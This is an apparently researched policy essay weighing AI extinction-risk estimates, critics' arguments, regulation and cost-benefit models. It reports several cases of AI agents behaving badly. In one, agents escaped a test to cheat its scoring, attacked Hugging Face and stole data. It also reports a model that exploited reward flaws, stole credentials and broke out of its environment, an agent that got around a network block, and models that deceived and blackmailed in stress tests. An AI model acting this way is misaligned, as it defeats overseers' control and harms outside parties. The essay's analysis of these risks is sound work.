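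*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median risk estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more, according to figures in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

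The median and the share can sound so different because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and everyone else says 5%, the median is 5%. If another 2% of respondents then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. The median's doubling between 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect only a small shift in opinion. A sizeable minority also gave large numbers, and how large they are affects the mean but not the median.

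The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the median answer to a narrower question, about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the general one. In the latest round, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. People who give answers 56 years apart to two such similar questions probably don't have a precise forecast in mind.

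Nine in ten of the people invited to the 2023 survey didn't reply. If none of them would have put the danger at 10% or more, the true share who would is about 5%, not 51%. That is very unlikely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do.

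Estimates are much higher among groups that were not chosen to be representative. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of about 50% before the event began. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Such researchers know the technology well, but many chose their jobs because they were already worried.

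Some surveys with alarming results cover disasters much smaller than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of predicting events.

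The AI Impacts answers all predate the incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent Cybernews poll, from October, that covers only 103 researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible.

### The case against using these numbers

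Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify such a probability and conclude that none works.

One way to estimate a risk is from past frequencies, as an insurer does when it uses the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these is much evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), Hinton called a 10% chance "not an unreasonable estimate" but acknowledged that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate.

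Researchers can sometimes use theory to estimate the risk of an event that no one has experienced. No asteroid has hit a modern civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust from an impact would darken the sky. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no such theory exists for AI, because the main unknowns are technical progress and how people govern AI.

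In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues in four steps that AI able to disempower humanity is possible by 2100, that competition will lead someone to build it, that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is hard, and that misaligned AI would seek power because power helps with most goals. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of disempowerment is 41%. With 50% for each step it is 6%, and with 20% it is 0.2%. The argument shows what someone must believe to be worried, but the probability of each step has to come from judgement.

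That leaves only pooled judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

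Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell from a forecaster's track record whether they habitually exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling the two apart by their average scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

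That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because the scores average over every kind of event, and the two forecasters differ only on rare ones. Someone could instead test the forecasters on rare events alone. If a forecaster gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and was right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. But this test wouldn't show whether someone who judges floods and coups well also judges superintelligence well, which is the more important problem.

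Averaging estimates doesn't resolve the uncertainty either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question. These models learned from text in which people argue about the same question, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects that averages mislead when estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But the overall probability of catastrophe can be higher than the risk someone thinks most likely, because it also includes the chance that the risk is large. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50% should give an overall probability of about 5%.

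Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of the danger are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make forecasts. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

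The best argument made by critics of sweeping controls is that whoever proposes coercion has to justify it, and this would still matter if forecasting improved somewhat. But that principle can't show that the danger is small. It also leaves out the people who never agreed to the risk. If AI companies might kill everyone, everyone has a stake in whether they are free to continue.

### Refusing to estimate is also a policy

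A government that declines to estimate the danger still has to decide whether to let companies keep developing AI. Letting them continue makes sense only if the danger is below some level, even if officials never write that level down. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of judgement when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either.

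Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates of the danger and do good even if it is negligible. Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also do good if the danger is high. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do when no policy meets both conditions.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they let people check who has been right about AI progress. This works for questions that will be answered within a year or two, and Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts. It helps less with extinction, because nobody could check the forecast afterwards.

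Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that both sides lack a baseline for measuring how much a policy would change the risk, which a government needs to know to judge the policy. For an asteroid, the baseline is what would happen if nobody acted. AI has no equivalent, because people create the danger and companies try to keep their systems under control anyway, if only to sell them. One researcher's 10% estimate may assume that governments regulate AI strictly, while another's may assume that they do nothing, and neither estimate shows how much a halt would help.

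### What the incidents of 2026 showed

The most important new evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test awarded points and how to cheat on it.

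Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that the agents also took data from another company, Modal Labs. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, their safety guardrails interfered. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights, which contained the agents.

Set against the path that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the attack is evidence for the early steps only.

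| Step towards extinction | Evidence from the July attack |
|---|---|
| AI does something dangerous that nobody authorised | Strong: agents broke out and attacked outside companies |
| This has serious effects | Moderate: they stole data |
| The effects spread widely | Weak: the known damage was limited |
| People can't stop them | Mixed: the first barriers failed, but the defenders succeeded |
| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | None |
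| People can't recover | None |

Nothing suggests that the agents meant to hurt anyone. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can do great damage while pursuing an ordinary goal like a test score. More importantly, the attack doesn't show that AI agents are able to survive for long against determined opposition, take over power grids or make a deadly virus, let alone kill people in every part of the world.

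Developers have found similar behaviour in their own laboratories. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that Anthropic's models have deceived people in stress tests and resorted to blackmail in simulated environments. Another Anthropic model, trained in a setting where it could exploit flaws in its reward system, broke out of a simulated environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. Researchers designed these situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would occur in normal use. Hubinger says that the danger from today's models is low, but he is concerned that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

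The evidence on capability is also incomplete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that the present pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't check those results. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that experimental systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including some that make them better at further changes, but that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

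The July attack, in which a large group of agents escaped and attacked another company, gives people who trusted companies to contain their own test systems good reason to worry more. MIRI's researchers have learned less from it because they expected failures of this kind. The attack should also concern critics who say that any path to extinction would pass visible checkpoints, since it looks a lot like one, even if many more lie between it and extinction.

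### Threat inflation

Some critics think the fear is mostly salesmanship. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and costly safety rules may keep out smaller rivals. New Humanist notes that some AI leaders seem sure that their own superintelligence would save humanity and that their competitors' would destroy it. People who study the danger also have an interest, since their jobs and donations depend on the danger. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invites people to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

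It is also reasonable to be suspicious of those who play down the danger. The investor Peter Thiel warned early that fear would lead to too much regulation, and he has put money into several AI companies, as New Humanist points out. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he dismissed the danger. Meta's current head of AI, Alexandr Wang, now warns of losing control of superintelligence. But Common Dreams reported in November that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, had noted that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

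A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Samrat X and Sharma argue both that AI executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone. Warnings are harder to explain as marketing when the speaker gives something up to make them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sound moderate in the press express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

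The AI Impacts survey is better evidence than any one resignation against the theory that warnings about AI are marketing. Half of the respondents gave at least 10%, even though researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The respondents may have picked up the industry's way of talking, but most have no product to promote by frightening people.

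Some people without an obvious stake reject the danger too. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told readers in November that there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the threat was "technofascists" using the technology. Her forecast is as confident as Yudkowsky's and no better supported by observed frequencies or theory.

### The critics' own forecasts

If being hypothetical counts against the danger from AI, it should also count against the disasters that critics expect from controlling it.

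| Sense of "hypothetical" | Permanent world tyranny caused by AI controls | War caused by AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented | Yes | Yes |
| Unmeasurable | Yes: past tyrannies were national and ended | Partly: attacks on nuclear programmes are a rough guide |
| Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Undemonstrated | Partly: governments have abused surveillance and emergency powers, but never worldwide or for ever | Less so: states have bombed sites to stop a technology, though no such attack has led to a nuclear war |

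Permanent tyranny is about as hypothetical as extinction by AI. There are no past cases from which to calculate a probability and no theory from which to derive one, and Caplan's probabilities were one economist's guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to Hinton's 10% apply just as strongly to them. There is better evidence for the risk of war over AI, because states have fought over dangerous technology before, but the probability of a nuclear war over a data centre is still a guess.

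Critics can answer that they don't need these forecasts, because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use force. They can then defend their conclusion without premise 3, but they give up the claim that control would be the greater existential danger. Supporters of a halt would be inconsistent if they asked governments to act on an unmeasurable risk of extinction but dismissed permanent tyranny as speculation.

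The everyday loss of rights is less hypothetical than worldwide authoritarian control. Governments have watched researchers, censored papers and collected records in bulk many times, and Penney measured some of the effect on what people read. A worldwide halt would involve some of this from the start. Thierer's contrast between real and hypothetical risks would be fair if he had used these losses as the real risk instead of authoritarian control.

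## Whether milder measures would be enough

Someone can take the danger from AI seriously and still oppose a halt if milder measures would deal with it. The critics' fifth premise is that they would, and a court would ask much the same question at the necessity step of the proportionality test. The critics claim that audits and better defences would lower the risk so far that a halt would do more harm than it prevented. Hardly anyone claims that these measures would rule out a catastrophe.

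### Soft law

Thierer proposes soft law instead, meaning informal rules and agreements that no court enforces. Above all, he wants governments and developers to keep talking, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over a direct line during the Cold War. His model is the internet, where engineers, companies and governments set technical standards by "rough consensus". He would have professional bodies write codes of conduct and small groups of countries fill the gaps. A new organisation, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, might audit developers who volunteered and award them a seal of approval.

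The comparison with the internet makes soft law for AI look more promising than it is. Companies have a strong reason to follow internet standards because they can't connect to everyone else without them, whereas an AI company that ignores a safety norm may get ahead. Thierer concedes that unenforceable treaties and "aspirational agreements" are unlikely to constrain the development of powerful systems, and it's hard to see why codes of conduct would do better. He argues that soft law may be the only option, though he would also keep narrow export controls and accepts that countries may sometimes have to act alone against a clear threat.

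### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to ignore estimates of extinction risk, have a more developed alternative. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. Governments would act in advance to limit the damage from accidents and to make shocks, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to hurt anyone.

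Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety controls on an AI model are weak when a request doesn't reveal how the output will be used. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. He asks a model to summarise someone's public profile, then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and neither shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they stop the attack whoever wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the checks where people buy dangerous materials and equipment.

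Their programme has four parts:

- *Protecting institutions* that AI could weaken, such as the free press.
- *Building knowledge*, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government.
- *Preparing defences*, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.
- *Spreading AI widely*, through open release of models, more competition and several regulators instead of one.

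Narayanan and Kapoor think all the measures they propose, except spreading AI widely, are worth taking whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that spreading AI could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to do it cautiously and be ready to change course.

They also argue that restricting who may hold powerful AI weakens defence. If thousands of products depended on a few companies' models, one flaw would expose them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' staff could study the models closely. Honest defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could build for themselves. Hugging Face's staff had a similar problem when safety guardrails hampered their response to the July attack.

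*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the same two authors and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, cites as a precedent the programs that find security flaws on a scale no human could match. These have been free to download for years and became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But the paper acknowledges that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage before defences improved, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly protected. It argues that governments have invested too little in resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Critics of sweeping controls can therefore say that a milder strategy exists, but they can't yet point to a government that has fully tried it.

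### MIRI's replies

Scher and colleagues give several reasons why milder measures would fail. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will gain a dangerous capability, so a regulator who waits for proof may get it only after a dangerous system exists. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, either. An auditor could check that a company had followed its own safety procedures, but would have no proven standard for judging whether those procedures were good enough.

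Scher and colleagues also doubt that defenders can keep up. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, AI may be able to attack power stations before anyone has used AI to secure them all. They consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Their examples make this plausible but don't justify so much confidence.

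Finally, other countries and better algorithms can undermine partial controls. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, saying that openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restrictions on leading companies gain only a few months. MIRI concludes that the controls must cover everyone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should use those months to strengthen their defences.

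How much weight these replies deserve depends on whether people could recover from a failure.

| MIRI's reply | If one failure would be final | If people could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict dangerous capabilities | Limits must come before the danger is visible | Regulators can tighten the rules after an accident |
| Defence may lag behind attack | One successful attack is enough | The lag may cost many lives, but defenders can catch up |
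| Partial controls leave gaps | One developer outside the rules can undo them | Rules that bind most developers prevent much of the harm |

The point about defence still partly holds without extinction, because a disease that killed a hundred million people would be a terrible way to learn. The other two points depend mostly on the harm being permanent. Scher and colleagues say that humanity could probably survive the wars, economic upheaval and misuse that AI might cause. Their case against milder measures is instead about a system that could permanently take power from humanity.

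Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system could arrive without earlier, smaller failures. They argue that a company wouldn't let AI make important decisions until it had done well at less important ones, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail those early trials. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it. People who fear superintelligence think it would defeat any test humans devised. There is little direct evidence on this, because no superintelligence exists. The July attack shows that a company's caution about deployment is not enough, since the agents escaped during a test.

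### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Companies' promises were severely tested in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February it dropped the pledge, and its new policy no longer commits it to stop when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Stopping alone may only help a less careful rival, but the pledge was meant for that situation.

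Both leading companies nevertheless paused some work within months. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools until it had better safeguards.

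The companies gave something up by making these pauses, which are evidence against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But OpenAI acted after its own agents had caused trouble, and each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. The companies were also trying to contain the systems they had, which is a much smaller task than making a superintelligence safe.

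On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

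Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new federal task force on AI, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Its job is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz. A task force with that aim may be reluctant to slow American companies down.

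The task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- *By 31 December 2026*, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that they don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- *By 31 January 2027*, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

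The checks on access to computer systems are a sensible response to the summer's incidents. But more than two months after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable with no legal penalty for companies that missed its dates.

### What binding law adds

The European Union has gone further, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. The Commission can demand documents and have independent experts evaluate a model. It can also require a company to restrict its model or take it off the European market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

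This is much stronger than soft law, but it isn't a sweeping control. It burdens a small number of developers, who can challenge a fine in court. Its main weakness is that it mostly applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has less power over a model that a company keeps for its own research. That gap is large if the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research inside a laboratory.

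American states have adopted narrower laws. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Illinois law requires audits, which the White House accord leaves to the companies' good faith. Such duties help most when failures are small enough to learn from. They also matter to people who fear a failure too severe to recover from, because outsiders otherwise see only what a company chooses to show them. Outsiders could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI invited them.

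### Slowing down without stopping

A government could also make companies spend more of their computing power on safety. Gan (2026), an economist, models such a rule in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A hypothetical company puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the model, the regulator makes the company move computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start, because early knowledge reduces all the later danger. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service.

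The rule cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Gan stresses that these figures come from a scenario built from people's judgements about the risk and are not estimates of the real danger.

In models of this kind, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the total danger over the period. The rule lowers *H* from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, removing about half the danger in each. Whether that is enough depends on the initial danger. Few people would accept the 51% chance of catastrophe that remains in the first case, and MIRI rejects even 10%, but if the chance started at 2%, halving it might well make a halt look excessive. The result also assumes that safety research works, which MIRI doubts. Inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from work that makes AI more capable, which Gan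 acknowledges is difficult.

### Staged controls

Under staged controls, governments would begin with transparency measures, such as incident reports and outside tests, and agree in advance which warning signs should trigger stricter rules. They might license large training runs if AI could do most AI research unaided, and order a temporary stop if systems repeatedly escaped control. *Radical Optionality* argues for the early steps. It says that AI may bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, so governments should keep their options open and build the capacity to oversee them.

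MIRI's draft treaty also includes a staged path. After making their first joint promises, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential systems, then test verification methods before any ban took effect. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. Their stages advance as political will grows, whereas a system of agreed warning signs is supposed to work even when that will is weak.

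Warning signs may come too late, since they help only if they leave enough time to respond before the danger arrives. The July attack was about as clear a warning as governments could expect, and the last date in the accord falls more than six months after it. That is over a third of the 18 months in Gan's scenario, and the accord's measures are only voluntary and domestic. A treaty would take much longer to negotiate. Agreeing on the response beforehand would save some of this time, but not if a system hid its abilities or a company denied that it had crossed the line. Anthropic's abandoned pledge was a staged control, and it shows that a warning sign does little good when the company bound by the rule can rewrite it.

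Critics worry instead that each stage makes the next one easier to impose. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if governments try to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, those capabilities will leak out within months, and governments will then want to control open models, published research and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask anyone who proposes such restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. That is a fair demand, and a staged plan can meet it more easily than most because it has to list its stages.

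Controls don't always escalate. As first written, a 1995 American bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also gave up most of its restrictions on encryption. But terrorism with dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of federal surveillance.

Controls triggered by early, ambiguous signs of danger leave more time to act but impose coercion on weaker evidence. A reasonable compromise would let regulators bring in reporting and testing automatically, but require a new vote of the legislature before anything as severe as a research ban. The law could also name signs that would loosen the rules, such as several years in which dangerous capabilities did not appear.

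Milder measures won't work if governments put off the cheap early steps. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose sweeping controls, warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

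## Ways of weighing the costs against the risk

If milder measures may not be enough, a government has to decide whether a sweeping control would prevent more harm than it causes. The answer depends partly on which decision rule the government uses.

### Expected value

Economists usually multiply the harm of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the smallest total. A rough version for AI controls needs five quantities:

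- *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the control.
- *r* is the fraction of that chance that the control removes.
- *q* is the control's net effect on the chance of lasting tyranny or a great war. It is negative if the control makes them less likely.
- *L* is how bad the tyranny or war would be compared with extinction, which counts as 1.
- *c* is the harm that the control does for certain, such as lost privacy and delayed medicines, on the same scale.

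The control is worth adopting if

*r* × *p* > *q* × *L* + *c*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *r* is 0.3, *q* is 2%, *L* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.5%. The right-hand side is then 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.015, and dividing by 0.3 gives a break-even *p* of 5%. Someone who accepts the 10% median from the latest survey of AI researchers would adopt this control, while someone who puts the danger at 1% would reject it.

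Now suppose the control also prevents a dangerous race, so that *q* is −1%. The expected benefit of avoiding the race exactly cancels the certain harm, so the break-even *p* is zero and any danger from AI at all would be enough to justify the control.

| Change to the first example | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The control prevents some tyranny or war (*q* = −1%) | 0% |
| It has no effect on tyranny or war (*q* = 0) | 1.7% |
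| It makes them much more likely (*q* = 5%) | 10% |
| Tyranny or war is as bad as extinction (*L* = 1) | 8.3% |
| The certain harm is four times as large (*c* = 2%) | 10% |
| Widespread cheating makes the control less effective (*r* = 0.1) | 15% |

A change of three percentage points in *q* is enough to reduce the evidence needed to justify a control from strong to almost none. So two people with the same estimate of the danger can reach opposite conclusions about a halt because one expects it to cause tyranny or war and the other expects it to prevent them.

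The right value of *c* depends on whose lives count. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, a *c* of 0.5% is as bad as 40 million deaths. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse, so the same certain harm gives a *c* of almost zero. But *L* need not shrink, because a permanent tyranny would also harm those generations.

Nobody can measure most of the rule's inputs, so its answer, however precise, is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. The rule also doesn't account for who suffers the harm, so a government following it could knowingly imprison innocent scientists if that lowered everyone else's risk enough.

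### What economists have calculated

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied whether to accept the danger and how much to spend on reducing it. In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), he considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), he found that explosive growth justifies the danger only if extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer, or if people expect to live much longer.

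Jones's later work values the remaining life of a typical American, about 40 years, at 180 times a year's consumption, or 4.5 times for each year of life. It also assumes that extra income loses value so quickly that even unlimited wealth would raise the value of each year only to 5.5. By a rough calculation, someone offered unlimited wealth in return for a chance *d* of dying at once should accept only if (1 − *d*) × 5.5 is more than 4.5, or *d* is below about 18%. Growth of 10% a year is a much smaller benefit, so it would justify a smaller risk. Longer life could justify a larger one, because a second 40 good years could be worth about as much as the first.

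Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and that people discount the future by 3% a year and are moderately averse to risk. If the danger comes all at once when AI takes over, developing the technology is worthwhile in their model only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. Results like this are sensitive to how much worse economists assume death is than living on an ordinary income, which can't be determined from growth figures.

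In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

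In his main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

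Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the danger from zero to 2% along with several other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it. In January, he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Jones uses a value of life to work out how much to spend on AI safety, but the same value can be used to estimate the benefit of a halt. If a halt removed 30% of a 1% danger, the benefit would be worth $30,000 per person, or about 3.5% of GDP a year for ten years. A halt that lowered growth by one percentage point a year would cost about 5% of GDP on average over that decade, before counting any loss of rights. The cost would therefore exceed the benefit, but if the halt removed the same share of a 10% danger, the benefit would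 be much larger than the cost. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, a milder measure than a halt.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only people who are alive now, whom he expects to die within decades if nobody builds it. In his simplest model, they have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence succeeds, it keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. Building it at once then lengthens people's expected lives if

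(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *x* below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time. In a simplified version of his model, suppose the danger starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while one person in 40 dies each year of other causes. Waiting the first year lowers the danger by 5 percentage points, but about 1.25% of people die that year who would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting stops being worthwhile after roughly nine years, when the danger has fallen to about 20%.

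In this version, a halt of 27 years would be best if the danger started at 95% and fell by 2% a year. A halt of several decades therefore makes sense on Bostrom's assumptions if catastrophe is close to certain and safety research is slow but still useful. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold roughly this view, but most surveyed researchers don't.

Bostrom's full models also usually give delays of less than ten years. Discounting the future can lengthen these delays, and an unwillingness to gamble with one's life does lengthen them. The prospect of a much better life after superintelligence shortens them, as does giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

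In his more detailed versions, he assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He concludes that developers should often move quickly until they have it, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. The weak point is the assumption that developers can contain the system during the pause. The July attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that they can.

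The choice to count only living people matters even more. Bostrom mentions his earlier paper, which found that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and future generations count. The question then is whether a delay lowers the total risk from all causes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a delay tends to lower the total if the risk from AI is large compared with other risks. Otherwise, a delay may raise the total, because superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered diseases.

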